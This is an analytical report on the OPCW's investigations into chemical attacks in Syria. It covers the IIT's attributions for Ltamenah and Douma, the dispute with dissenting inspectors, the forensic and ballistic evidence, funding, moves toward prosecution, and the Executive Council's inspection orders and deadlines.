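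These fragments are also relevant to Syria's claim that it had converted 2,000 bomb casings to conventional weapons. Specialists told the IIT that a converted M4000 would have broken into smaller pieces with sharper edges and thrown them further.

#### The aircraft

People in opposition areas ran a network of spotters who watched air bases, listened to pilots' radio traffic and warned towns of incoming aircraft. The IIT compared the network's information with other flight data and with witness accounts. On 24 March a Su-22 left Shayrat between 5:30 and 5:45 and attacked Ltamenah. On 30 March a Su-22 took off at 5:36, was flying north at about 5:50 and was back at 6:03.

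The IIT considered these times consistent with a strike at about six, but they imply that the bomb fell shortly before then. Shayrat is 95 kilometres from Ltamenah, so a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour would have needed more than six minutes to return. The discrepancy is small, but it shows how much depends on records whose sources the IIT did not name. Other flight data ruled out the American-led coalition, whose aircraft did not fly over the area on any of the three days. Russian aircraft did operate there, but Russia had retired its own version of the Su-22 by 1998.

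#### Could someone have staged the attacks?

Syria and its allies had long claimed that armed groups staged chemical attacks to discredit the government. The IIT worked out how a group might have done this, and acknowledged that the craters alone were also consistent with a charge set off on the ground.

Munitions specialists rejected the possibility that a group had staged the 30 March incident by placing an empty M4000 at the site, blowing it open and adding sarin. They did so because the recovered fuze had worked normally on impact and showed no damage from an extra charge. The sealed plugs are also evidence against staging.

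A group might instead have captured bombs or sarin from the army. The IIT found no sign that the government had lost control of either, but the government was the party most likely to know of a loss, and it was not answering questions. Syria's earlier statements make up for much of this missing evidence. It had repeatedly said that its stockpile was always under its full control and that it had used or destroyed every M4000 by November 2013. It could not blame stolen weapons without admitting that one of those statements was false.

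The most elaborate possibility was that fighters had collected contaminated fragments from an old test range and scattered them in Ltamenah. The IIT found one range where Syria had tested sarin in warheads and bombs, up to 2009. Fighters close to Islamic State had reached the surrounding area, but the IIT could not confirm that they took the range itself. The IIT also received information that Syria had tested the M4000 there only with sulphur mustard.

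A simpler objection to the staging theory is that almost nobody heard about the attack of 24 March. The FFM learned of it only while investigating Khan Shaykhun. A group that had obtained nerve agent and timed its release for when a Syrian jet was overhead would surely have told the press. The IIT also found nothing to suggest that a unit had acted without orders. The combined evidence on the two sarin attacks is very strong.

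#### The chlorine attack on the hospital

The evidence for the 25 March case is different. Ltamenah's hospital was in a cave to protect it from air strikes. Witnesses said a helicopter dropped a cylinder that broke through the roof of the entrance and released yellow gas. A surgeon who was operating at the time died a few hours later.

The IIT never obtained the cylinder. It had a forensic institute build a three-dimensional model from photographs. In the model, the hole in the roof was about 60 centimetres across and the cylinder 38, so the cylinder could have passed through. Three examiners separately compared images from inside and outside the hospital and agreed that the images almost certainly showed the same cylinder. Soil near the recovered cylinders contained more chloride than soil 50 or 150 metres away.

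Investigators could not chemically link the gas to Syria, because chlorine has no signature like that of the sarin. A medical expert could not say with high confidence that chlorine had caused the recorded symptoms. Investigators therefore relied mainly on witnesses, spotters who had reported two helicopters leaving Hama air base, and the fact that the government's opponents had no aircraft in the area. That is enough for reasonable grounds, but the case is weaker than for the sarin attacks, and readers cannot tell this from the phrase "reasonable grounds" because investigators used it for both.

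#### Who gave the orders?

The IIT thought attacks of this kind required orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces. Several sources told it that on 21 March senior Republican Guard officers had passed on orders to prepare "items" for the defence of Hama. The orders went to former members of Branch 450, the unit that had once stored and mixed Syria's chemical weapons. The IIT also received information that ingredients for sarin were at Him Shinshar, the complex that the United States, Britain and France bombed a year later.

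The investigators could not establish the specific chain of command with enough certainty to report one. The public version of the report omits the names of the officers it mentions, but member states can read them in another classified annex. Syria rejected the report "in form and in substance", according to McLeish. The Executive Council gave Syria a deadline to respond to the findings, and the Conference later suspended some of its rights.

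### The five reports

By December 2026 the IIT had issued five reports on seven attacks.

| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force used sarin twice and chlorine once |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders |
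| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State fired sulphur mustard from artillery |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder |

The Marea report covered a different attack from the one the JIM had blamed on Islamic State, which took place in the same town eleven days earlier. Of the five reports, the one on Douma caused the fiercest argument, over evidence that former OPCW inspectors had disputed.

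The FFM had already established that someone used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon in Kafr Zeita (OPCW, 2022). The IIT investigated from March 2024 to December 2025. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian Mi-8/17 helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder between 19:00 and 19:40, and that the cylinder struck a cave system in the Wadi al-Aanz valley. In March 2026, the OPCW (2026) corrected the report by adding a note to its table of cylinder markings that such cylinders have many uses. This caution is sensible because a marking on an industrial cylinder cannot show who turned it into a weapon.

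The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which has documented abuses in the war since 2011, welcomed the report and described itself as a primary source for all five reports (SNHR (2026)). Investigators who could not enter Syria needed such groups. But an organisation that campaigns for accountability has an interest in the outcome, which makes physical evidence and cross-checking more important.

The work has been slow. The Kafr Zeita report appeared more than nine years after the attack. In six and a half years the IIT reported on seven incidents. Six were among the 33 it could have taken up in 2019, and the seventh was Kafr Zeita, which the FFM confirmed later. Three attacks from April 2014 remain on the original shortlist, and in December 2025 the Secretariat asked Syria's new government for information about them.

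An IIT member first entered Syria in February 2025, with the Director-General's delegation. The new authorities recognised the Secretariat's mandates, removing the obstacle that had kept the team out under Assad. The Office of Special Missions now coordinates the IIT's work too.

### Who pays for the investigations

After losing the vote on the 2018 decision, its opponents fought it through the OPCW's regular budget. Members had usually adopted the budget by consensus, but in November 2018 the opponents forced a vote, and the Conference approved the next year's budget by 99 to 27. A year later it voted 106 to 19 for a budget that included money for the IIT.

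Voluntary contributions have paid for much of the OPCW's work in Syria. By March 2026 the European Union and 28 states had given or pledged 64 million euros to the Trust Fund for Syria Missions, according to the OPCW. The states included the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. None was from Africa or the Middle East, and neither Russia nor China contributed. The total excludes more than 48 million euros that the OPCW received in 2013 and 2014 for destroying the declared weapons.

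Donors can stop paying for the missions, and a government under investigation can say that its accusers are funding the case against it. No public evidence shows that a donor influenced a finding, and the reports blaming Islamic State and the many cases the FFM did not confirm suggest that none did. Still, regular funding would have denied critics an easy argument. The IIT also gave limited resources as a reason for examining only a shortlist of attacks.

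### From findings to prosecutions

Because only a court can convict a person the IIT names, the 2018 decision requires the Secretariat to preserve its evidence and provide it to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), a UN body that helps prosecutors build cases over serious crimes in Syria. The IIIM was created by the UN General Assembly, where, as in the OPCW's Conference, no state has a veto. The General Assembly created it in December 2016, almost a year before the JIM's mandate expired, although Bertha describes it as a response to the end of the JIM.

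The IIT organised its files for such later use. It kept them on a network with no outside connection, logged who opened each record and had professional translators check what interpreters said in interviews. The reasonable-grounds standard is close to the one the International Criminal Court applies when issuing arrest warrants, but prosecutors would need more than the IIT's reports to win a conviction.

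The Secretariat reviews material before deciding whether to transfer it, and in March 2026 it was still doing so. The rules protect confidential information and allow witnesses' details to be used only in ways each witness has agreed to. This slows prosecutors down, but it helps protect witnesses, and the IIT had reliable reports that people who knew about chemical attacks faced threats.

In October 2020, without waiting for the OPCW, three human rights organisations filed a criminal complaint in Germany, whose courts can try international crimes committed abroad. The complaint concerned the sarin attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun and drew on testimony from senior Syrian officers and scientists. According to McLeish, the evidence apparently indicated that Maher al-Assad, the president's brother, had given the operational order for the Ghouta attack, and that the use of sarin required the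 president's approval.

Testimony of that kind is easier to challenge than written orders. In October 2026 Syria gave the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the former government's chemical programme, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). If the documents include military orders or flight records from March 2017, investigators may be able to establish the chain of command that the IIT could not.

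## Was the finding on Douma sound, and how was the dispute handled?

In March 2019 the FFM concluded that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a town about 10 kilometres from Damascus. Two OPCW inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed, and leaks made their objections public. In January 2023 the IIT supported the FFM's finding and blamed the Syrian air force. The FFM's finding was probably right, but in 2019 the OPCW published too little evidence for outsiders to check it. The inquiry that followed the leaks did not consider whether the inspectors' objections had merit.

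### Two weeks to reach the site

By April 2018 Douma was the last part of eastern Ghouta that the government had not retaken. Talks with Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that held the town, broke down on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. The next evening residents reported a chemical attack. Yellow industrial gas cylinders were found in two apartment buildings. One lay on a rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole in the floor, and the IIT later counted 43 deaths in that building. The other lay on a bed in an empty building with a large hole in its roof. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the following morning.

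Syria denied the attack and accused the group's media wing of fabricating it. On 10 April Syria asked the OPCW to send the FFM, which was already preparing to go. The full team was in Damascus by 15 April, the day after the American, British and French air strikes. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), unexploded munitions and suspected sleeper cells kept the inspectors out of Douma. On 18 April, while a security team was checking the route, attackers fired on it and threw a grenade, reportedly killing two people. The inspectors reached the balcony on 21 April and the bedroom on 25 April.

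By then families had buried the dead, so there were no autopsies. Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings within hours, so inspectors could look only for its by-products. Someone had rotated the balcony cylinder and removed most of its metal frame. Syrian officials also declined to open some locked apartments in the building where people had died, saying they had no authority to force the doors.

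However, the delay makes it less likely that someone planted traces of chlorine. Government forces and Russian military police controlled Douma when the FFM took its samples, so Jaysh al-Islam could no longer plant them, and the forces in control had no reason to.

### What the FFM concluded

The FFM's interim findings, which the OPCW (2018) summarised on 6 July, ruled out the early reports of sarin as far as the samples allowed. Laboratories found no nerve agents or their breakdown products in the environmental samples or in blood plasma. They did find "various chlorinated organic chemicals" in samples from both sites, and the team was still working out what these results meant.

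In its final report of 1 March 2019, the FFM went further and found reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was "likely molecular chlorine" (chlorine gas). It relied on samples, witnesses, videos and the work of three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. The experts thought the cylinder on the balcony had made the hole beneath it, and the other had broken through the roof and bounced to where it lay. The FFM called it "possible" that the cylinders were the source of the chlorine. It could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical.

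### What the two inspectors disputed

Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped measure and document the evidence, thought people had probably placed the cylinders by hand. He gave his reasons in an "Engineering Assessment" dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report. The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of mostly British academics, published the assessment on its website that May.

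Henderson assumed a helicopter would have dropped the cylinders from at least 500 metres. He calculated a cylinder falling that far would have gone through the balcony. Since it had not, he concluded that someone had probably placed it in an existing crater. He could not find a way for the cylinder in the bedroom to have passed through the hole with its valve intact, or to have bounced onto the bed.

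The second inspector, whom the OPCW calls Inspector B and has not named, had helped draft the interim report. In June 2018 he complained by email to a senior official that edits to the draft misrepresented the evidence. WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019. The edited draft described the levels of chlorinated chemicals as high, although he said that most were in the range of parts per billion. It stated that chlorine had probably come from the cylinders, a claim he thought the evidence could not support. It also left out a discussion of why the victims' symptoms did not seem to fit chlorine.

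His complaint about the editing probably had some effect. A June draft, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), referred to "findings and conclusions". The July summary postponed final conclusions and did not mention chlorine gas. But the final report, eight months later, returned to chlorine gas without publishing the concentrations he had questioned.

A whistleblower known as "Alex", generally taken to be Inspector B, made more allegations. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) quotes a second-hand account of Alex saying that most of the Douma team considered the reports "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent". Alex made no public statement at that stage, and nobody has published a survey of the team's views.

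The Working Group's *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* criticised the procedure. Its complaint that the report had missed a 30-day deadline was mistaken, because the FFM had none. Its complaint about anonymity was stronger, because a team leader had signed another FFM report in July 2018 but nobody signed the one on Douma. The note's inference that he had not written the Douma report is a guess. The note also recorded that on 14 March 2019 the Executive Council voted down a proposal for the whole team to give a briefing.

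José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, also urged the organisation to hear the inspectors. Member states had removed him in 2002 under American pressure. Russia invited him to brief the UN Security Council in October 2020, but the Council voted not to let him speak. Refusing to hear him was a mistake even if he was wrong, because it let his supporters say that nobody would listen.

### The inquiry into the leak

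The Secretariat answered governments more readily than it answered its own staff. In May 2019 it replied in writing to technical objections from Syria and Russia (OPCW, 2019). Two months later the Director-General opened an investigation into how Henderson's assessment had become public.

External investigators interviewed 29 people for the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which describes the two men's roles as follows:

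| | Inspector A (Henderson) | Inspector B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Supported the FFM from the Damascus command post, but was not a member | Member of the FFM for the first time |
| Visits to Douma | Went to some sites, took samples at a hospital and measurements at one location | None, because he had not completed the required training |
| Later work | Listed the information held on the cylinders | Helped to draft the interim report |
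| Left the OPCW | May 2019 | August 2018 |

The investigators found that the FFM's team leader had told Henderson to stop contacting outside companies about an engineering study. Henderson then recruited university professors, told them the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive containing highly protected material. He later got written permission from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. They also concluded that Inspector B had discussed confidential information with staff who had no need to know it. The investigators could not establish that either man had sent the assessment to the website.

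If these findings are correct, Henderson broke rules that exist for good reason, since leaked material can expose witnesses. But the account is one-sided because neither man cooperated with the investigators, and the OPCW would not accept the conditions Inspector B set for reviewing the draft report.

The OPCW also used the inquiry to question how much the two men knew. The FFM did most of its analysis in its last seven months, after both had stopped working on it, and Henderson had not seen the outside experts' reports. Inspector B had confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report as released. These are good reasons to doubt that either man knew the whole case, but they do not show that Henderson's calculation was wrong or that the concentrations of chlorinated chemicals were high. The inquiry's investigators had no mandate to re-examine the evidence and did not try.

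### Was it chlorine gas?

The IIT investigated Douma from January 2021 to December 2022 and considered four broad scenarios. Chemical weapons might have been delivered by air, by ground launch or by hand, or someone might have faked a chemical attack by using conventional weapons and adding chemicals later. The OPCW (2023) report is much more detailed than the FFM's and discusses Henderson's assessment directly.

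Household bleach also leaves chlorinated chemicals behind, so the IIT looked for substances that bleach was unlikely to produce. Building materials and fabrics can contain phenols, ring-shaped molecules to which chlorine atoms attach one at a time, each making the next harder to attach. Bleach can produce trichlorophenol, which has three chlorine atoms, but the IIT found no scientific report of bleach producing tetrachlorophenol, which has four. Tetrachlorophenol can also come from the wood preservative pentachlorophenol, where it is an impurity, but the relevant samples contained none of that preservative.

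The most useful samples were conifer wood, which provided another way to test for chlorine gas. The gas turns chemicals in the wood into trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, and the IIT's chemist knew of no other single chemical that would produce both.

| Sample | Who collected it | What laboratories found |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete from the edge of the balcony crater | FFM | Trichlorophenol |
| Concrete from the room below the crater | A third party, on 8 April | Trichlorophenol and tetrachlorophenol |
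| Wooden support of a water tank in the same building's basement | FFM | Trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride |
| Copper wire from the room below the crater | FFM | Corrosion typical of chlorine gas |
| Pillow cover in the bedroom | FFM | Trichlorophenol and tetrachlorophenol |
| Wood from the bed | FFM | Trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride |

The tetrachlorophenol from the building where people died was found in a sample that the FFM had not collected. The IIT reconstructed who had held the sample until a laboratory received it on 24 July 2018, but it is weaker evidence than the rest. The basement wood and the copper wire point to chlorine gas even without that sample. A video from about an hour after the attack also points to chlorine gas. In it, the end of the balcony cylinder looks white, but it was yellow in pictures taken the next day. The IIT thought the white coating was frost, which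 forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly.

The IIT answered Inspector B's complaint about trace amounts only indirectly. Its report contains no concentrations for these chemicals. Instead, a laboratory treated pieces of the sampled wood with concentrated chlorine to see how much more trichlorophenol would form. The amount rose about fivefold in the most exposed pieces and a hundredfold in the least exposed, which suggests that the most exposed pieces had already reacted with a lot of chlorine. Wood at floor level had reacted more than wood two metres up, as expected for a gas 2.5 times as dense as air.

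A few parts per billion can be good evidence if the chemical does not normally occur in a home. A control sample from 20 metres away contained no reportable chlorinated phenols. Still, outside chemists would need the figures to judge the evidence themselves. Scientists had also not described the test on conifer wood before the Douma investigation, which made it hard to fake but meant that little research supported it.

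The chemical evidence makes it very unlikely that someone faked the attack with bleach. But it cannot show how the cylinders arrived, because someone who carried a full cylinder upstairs and opened it would leave the same traces. Russia seems to have recognised this. Its officers said in April 2018 that they had found no sign of chemical weapons in Douma, but by May 2019 it no longer contested that the cylinders might have held chlorine gas. The main dispute was then whether the cylinders had fallen from the air.

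### Did the cylinders fall from the air?

Henderson's argument about the balcony depended on his minimum height of 500 metres, and the IIT found no justification for that figure in his paper. If a cylinder falling 500 metres should have gone through the balcony, and this one did not, the simplest conclusion is that it fell from lower down. Without air resistance, an object dropped from height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. The table applies this formula to the heights in dispute. Air resistance would make the real speeds somewhat lower.

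| Drop height | Speed without air resistance | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 18 m/s | Height above the bedroom roof of the tallest building next to it; too slow to break the roof |
| 140 m | 52 m/s | Lowest height that fits the damage to the bedroom roof |
| 175 m | 59 m/s | Fits the damage at both sites, if the balcony cylinder did not hit a wall first |
| 500 m | 99 m/s | Henderson's minimum |
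| 1,000 m | 140 m/s | Fast enough to damage the bedroom floor as well, which did not happen |

Henderson's point about the hole in the bedroom roof was reasonable but not decisive. The hole was 166 centimetres long, and the IIT's experts estimated that the cylinder and its frame measured 167.5 centimetres before the impact. But the impact bent the tail fins and tore the end of the frame, which would have shortened the cylinder and frame to about 150 centimetres.

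It is harder to explain how the cylinder ended up on the bed. The hole in the roof was near the opposite corner of the room, and the cylinder came to rest pointing the other way. The IIT's ballistics expert thought it could have turned as it broke through the roof, hit the floor slowly and bounced. The IIT argued that the bed was "as unlikely as any other location within the room". Any exact resting place is unlikely, but we can't infer from that how likely a 300-kilogram object was to bounce onto a bed. Someone might also have moved the cylinder before the first witnesses arrived around midnight, which would not affect whether it had come through the roof.

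The IIT's modelling also has limits. Its trajectory expert ran almost 80,000 simulations, in which small changes in how the cylinder left the helicopter greatly changed how it landed. In one pair, a starting angle of 101 degrees produced a flat landing like the one in the bedroom, while 105 degrees produced a nose-first landing. The simulations therefore show that a helicopter could have caused both impacts, but not how likely those impacts were. The physical tests, which used replicas dropped from 16 metres, ruled out a drop from the neighbouring building but did not include a drop from 140 metres.

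The experts could not agree whether the cylinder at the balcony had hit a wall before it hit the balcony. If it had, nobody can calculate how far it fell. The IIT's expert found that a cylinder falling straight down could perforate the balcony at about 30 metres per second, and that an angled impact at 55 metres per second reproduced the crater. The report does not explain in any detail why a cylinder travelling that fast stopped with its nose in the hole.

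Russia also objected that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, because fighters might shoot them down. The IIT itself had suggested in its Ltamenah report that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the danger by day. It replied that the Douma attack came after sunset, that pilots considered heights up to 1,000 metres feasible, and that a missile system Jaysh al-Islam had captured was no longer in use. The IIT had records of when the helicopters flew, but its Douma report cites no measurement of their altitude, and neither Syria nor Russia supplied official flight data. The IIT inferred the low altitude from the damage, and this remains the weakest part of the case for an air drop.

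Placing the cylinders by hand is still the less likely explanation. People would have had to carry two loads of almost 300 kilogrammes each up several flights of stairs, in two buildings under heavy bombardment, and get one through a narrow door or small window. They would also have needed holes that looked as if falling cylinders had made them. The balcony cylinder had marks matching a metal mesh on the roof, as if it had struck the mesh at speed, and its valve had broken off. Both cylinders had frames with fins and wheels like those found at Ltamenah and Saraqib. Staging the attack with real gas would also mean that someone inside a besieged town had killed dozens of its residents.

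### Did the deaths fit chlorine?

At moderate concentrations, chlorine causes fluid to build up in the lungs over three or four hours, so people usually have time to get away. The bodies in Douma lay close together on floors and stairs, some with foam around the mouth, which made Inspector B's doubts understandable. But chlorine can kill within minutes at concentrations above 400 parts per million, and the IIT answered that the concentration in Douma had been at least 1,000.

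Two computer models supported this, indicating that gas from the balcony would have cut off escape from the third floor in about 20 seconds and from the second in 60, and made every floor deadly within three minutes. The Director-General told the Security Council that some people stayed in the basement because of the air strikes, while others climbed towards the source because they knew that chlorine sinks, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The models assumed that the cylinder had released chlorine, so they show that it could have killed people within minutes but do not independently confirm that it did.

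A toxicologist who had not worked on the case before studied anonymised accounts from 55 people and found them consistent with a sudden release of chlorine. The IIT attributed contorted limbs and loss of bladder control, which might suggest a nerve agent, to seizures from lack of oxygen. But it also listed constricted pupils, another classic sign of nerve agents, among the effects visible in videos, and did not explain them when it discussed nerve agents. The absence of nerve agent from the samples is still a strong reason to conclude that none was used.

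Critics also pointed to signs that people had moved bodies during the night. The IIT considered whether someone had brought in the bodies of people who had died elsewhere. It saw no wounds in the verified images, and the stiffness of the bodies early on 8 April suggested that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. That timing does not rule out deaths in another building the same afternoon, and autopsies might have settled the question.

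Piers Robinson, a scholar of propaganda who was a member of the Working Group, rejected the IIT's report in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* as another attempt to cover up what had happened. Gaps remain, but the charge of a cover-up goes much too far. The IIT described its assumptions, published its main simulation results and quoted the argument it was rejecting.

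### Who flew the helicopter?

Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight records showed no helicopters over Douma from 17:40 until 19:04, and then at least five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters over the town during the half hour the witnesses gave. Five had taken off from Dumayr air base, 32 kilometres away, at times consistent with reaching Douma in that period. The IIT checked seven bases within range, and only Dumayr was active between 19:00 and 20:00.

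Only Syria and Russia controlled the airspace, and both flew this type of helicopter. Russian forces were also stationed at Dumayr. The IIT blamed Syria because the Syrian air force had assigned seven of these helicopters to the Tiger Forces, an elite unit at Dumayr, and had dropped similar cylinders elsewhere. The IIT had no conclusive information that anyone else was flying the helicopters seen over Douma. This evidence is enough to meet the "reasonable grounds" standard, but it is weaker than the evidence at Ltamenah, where the sarin matched the Syrian stockpile.

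At least two sources told the IIT that officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening, at the request of the Tiger Forces' commander, Souheil al-Hassan. The IIT did not rely on this claim because it could not corroborate it well enough. It also set aside an alleged radio transcript because the timing did not match. Excluding this evidence makes the rest of the report more credible. According to CNBC Africa's *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*, the inquiry identified four alleged perpetrators from one air force unit, but the public version omitted their names. The OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's Remarks* (2023) left the fight against impunity to the organisation's political bodies and the courts.

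### Handling disagreement inside a team

The OPCW could have dealt with much of this dispute in 2019 by borrowing a rule from the treaty. Part II of the Verification Annex, which contains the general rules for inspections, lets inspectors attach "differing observations" to a final report. The FFM was not a treaty inspection, but nothing prevented the Secretariat from doing the same. The FFM's report could have included Henderson's calculation and a reply in a few pages. Instead, Henderson shared the assessment with the IIT in 2019, and the OPCW did not answer it publicly in detail until 2023.

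A right to attach a dissent needs limits. Henderson was not a member of the FFM and had not seen all the evidence, so a team leader could fairly have asked him to read the experts' reports before filing a dissent. That would have tested his argument against better information and might have changed his mind. Someone who leaves before the investigation ends, as Inspector B did, could file a dated statement on the evidence available at that point.

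It would also help if the people who did the work signed each version of a report, or recorded why they would not. Nobody would then have to guess who wrote it or whether most of the team objected. Any inspectors who needed anonymity for their safety could sign a confidential copy that member states can read. The same record would show what senior officials had changed in a draft.

The outside experts are a harder problem because the FFM and the IIT both withheld their names. This may have protected them from harassment, but it left readers unable to check their qualifications or independence. The IIT described its experts' fields and stated that several had never worked on Douma before, which helped a little. A panel of scientists chosen by governments on both sides of the dispute could have checked the experts' names and calculations in private.

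The three engineering reports that the FFM commissioned were still unpublished in 2023. The Secretariat could release them with the names removed, along with the concentrations of the chlorinated chemicals, without endangering a witness. After the leak, however, it announced more confidentiality training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of the secrecy rules, none of which gave inspectors a better way to disagree.

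Nobody can now settle the remaining engineering questions by examining the cylinders. Syria took them into storage in 2018, saying it would keep them secure for its own investigation. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an air strike the previous month had destroyed both.

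## What happened when member states ordered inspections and set deadlines?

While the special teams investigated, the OPCW's member states gave Syria orders. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered regular inspections at two branches of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the government agency that developed Syria's chemical weapons. In July 2020 it gave Syria 90 days to meet three demands. Syria met none, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights.

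### The order to inspect Barzah and Jamrayah

The 2016 order was the closest Syria came to a challenge inspection. The Council issued it after the JIM blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks. The Council told the Secretariat to inspect the centre's Barzah and Jamrayah sites twice a year and take samples, with "full and unfettered access" to every building and room (OPCW, 2016). The Secretariat would choose the dates, and the inspections would continue until the Council decided to end them.

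On paper, the order was stronger than a challenge inspection because it had no managed access rules or 84-hour limit, and inspectors could return without a new request. But it set no deadline for admitting the team after notice, and it didn't require anyone to watch the exits in the meantime. The Council also declared, as it had in 2013, that its decision set no precedent.

The lack of a deadline mattered at the first inspection. The table compares the dates in the OPCW's *First Inspections at the Barzah and Jamrayah Syrian Scientific Studies and Research Centre Facilities* (2017) with the time limits for a challenge inspection at the minimum 12 hours' notice.

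| Step | First inspections, 2017 | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat notifies the state | 19 January | Hour 0 |
| Team is due to arrive | 29 January (day 10) | Hour 12 |
| State asks for a postponement | About 27 January, citing security | No such right |
| Team travels | 25 February (day 37) | In time to land at hour 12 |
| Inspections begin | 26 February (day 38) | Hour 120 (day 5) at the latest |
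| Inspections end | 5 March, after eight days at two sites | 84 hours after entry, unless extended |

Syria had 38 days to prepare, whereas a challenge inspection under the treaty would have allowed five. Most of that time came from the postponement. The Director-General gave no details of the security threat, or of what had changed when Syria later signalled that the visit could go ahead. Even without the postponement, Syria would have had ten days to empty a building, because the Secretariat had planned to give that much notice.

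The inspectors did not visit every area, but the Director-General's account indicates that this was their choice. The first visit was mainly a survey, in which they toured each site and then picked the buildings they wanted to enter. Syria let them into all of those, and they checked every room. This does not support Greengarden's inference that the inspectors had been unable to get the unfettered access the Council had ordered. However, a government with five weeks' warning could have hidden things in any building they passed over.

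Greengarden was right that the published account lacks detail. The inspectors took four samples, two at each site, and two designated laboratories found no scheduled chemicals in them. The Director-General did not say what the samples were or how the laboratories had tested them. Chlorine is not a scheduled chemical, so the result could not confirm or rule out Greengarden's suspicion that Barzah stored it.

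The inspectors and Syria also agreed at the outset on ways to protect information that Syria considered sensitive and unrelated to the Convention. The order had included no such protection, so their agreement restored a form of managed access in practice. According to the Director-General, this did not hinder the inspectors.

### What the later rounds found

The Secretariat carried out ten rounds of inspections by the end of 2023. The published results of six of them are as follows.

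| Round | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–March 2017 | No scheduled chemicals |
| 2 | November 2017 | No scheduled chemicals |
| 3 | November 2018 | A Schedule 2 chemical in a sample from Barzah |
| 6 | November 2019 | No reported inconsistencies; building work at both sites |
| 9 | September 2022 | Large quantities of a chemical with both civilian and military uses |
| 10 | December 2023 | No new explanation for either chemical |

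Syria never adequately explained the Schedule 2 chemical, a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent. Syria and the Secretariat exchanged six diplomatic notes about it between November 2019 and June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Executive Council Decision EC-83/DEC.5* (2020). The Director-General reported only that the technical information was insufficient and did not describe Syria's explanation. When inspectors raised the matter again in person in December 2023, five years after taking the sample, Syrian officials had nothing to add. The OPCW reported the same answer about the chemical seen in 2022, which it did not name.

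The order's main advantage was that it required repeated inspections. The first two rounds produced clean reports, and a single challenge inspection in 2017 would probably have done the same. Because the inspectors kept coming back, they found something on the third round and could ask about it on the tenth. They could also track changes at the two sites. In late 2018 they found building work at both and told Syria to give notice of such work in future (al-bab, 2020), which it did the following July. Syria later notified them of a plan to build an incinerator for chemical waste at the centre, which mattered because an incinerator can also destroy evidence. By December 2023 Syria had put the project on hold, blaming rising costs.

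The Secretariat completed all six rounds of inspections ordered for the first three years, but only four of the eight ordered for the next four years. The pandemic caused part of the shortfall by delaying both rounds due in 2020.

Another part of the 2016 order produced no inspections. The Council told the Secretariat to visit the sites that the JIM had linked to the preparation, storage and delivery of chemical weapons "as soon as security conditions permit". Seven years later, the Secretariat was still assessing those conditions.

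### Ninety days to meet three demands

The next order followed the IIT's report of April 2020, which blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks on Ltamenah. McLeish recounts that the United States suggested giving Syria "a prescribed time frame" to put matters right. A deadline mattered legally because, under Article XII of the Convention, the Conference can suspend a member's rights if the Council has asked the member to correct a problem by a certain date and the member has failed to do so.

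France submitted the draft decision on behalf of 40 delegations, and the Council adopted it on 9 July 2020. The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) lists 29 votes in favour, three against (China, Iran and Russia) and nine abstentions. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained.

Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, called the decision the OPCW's most formal finding that a state had violated the treaty since 1997. It required Syria to do three things within 90 days:

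1. Declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah.
2. Declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin and any chlorine meant for use as a weapon, along with the related facilities.
3. Resolve every outstanding issue in its original declaration.

Syria could not meet the first demand, to name the factory, without admitting that the weapons were its own, and it had rejected the Ltamenah report outright. The third demand gave it 90 days to resolve a list of issues that both sides had failed to resolve in six years. Syria made some effort, and the Secretariat closed three issues in that time, but 19 remained. On 14 October, the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had completed none of the three measures.

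The deadline was therefore unlikely to get information from Syria. It was more useful as a step towards a penalty, because once it had passed nobody could argue that Syria had not been given a chance to comply.

### The air bases that inspectors never reached

The July 2020 decision also ordered inspections at the Shayrat and Hama air bases, from which the IIT believed the aircraft in the Ltamenah attacks had flown. The Secretariat delayed them, citing security. In December 2023 it was monitoring the situation and promised to tell Syria when it was ready to inspect. In May 2026, almost six years after the decision, it had inspected neither base, and the OPCW was still waiting for "favourable security conditions".

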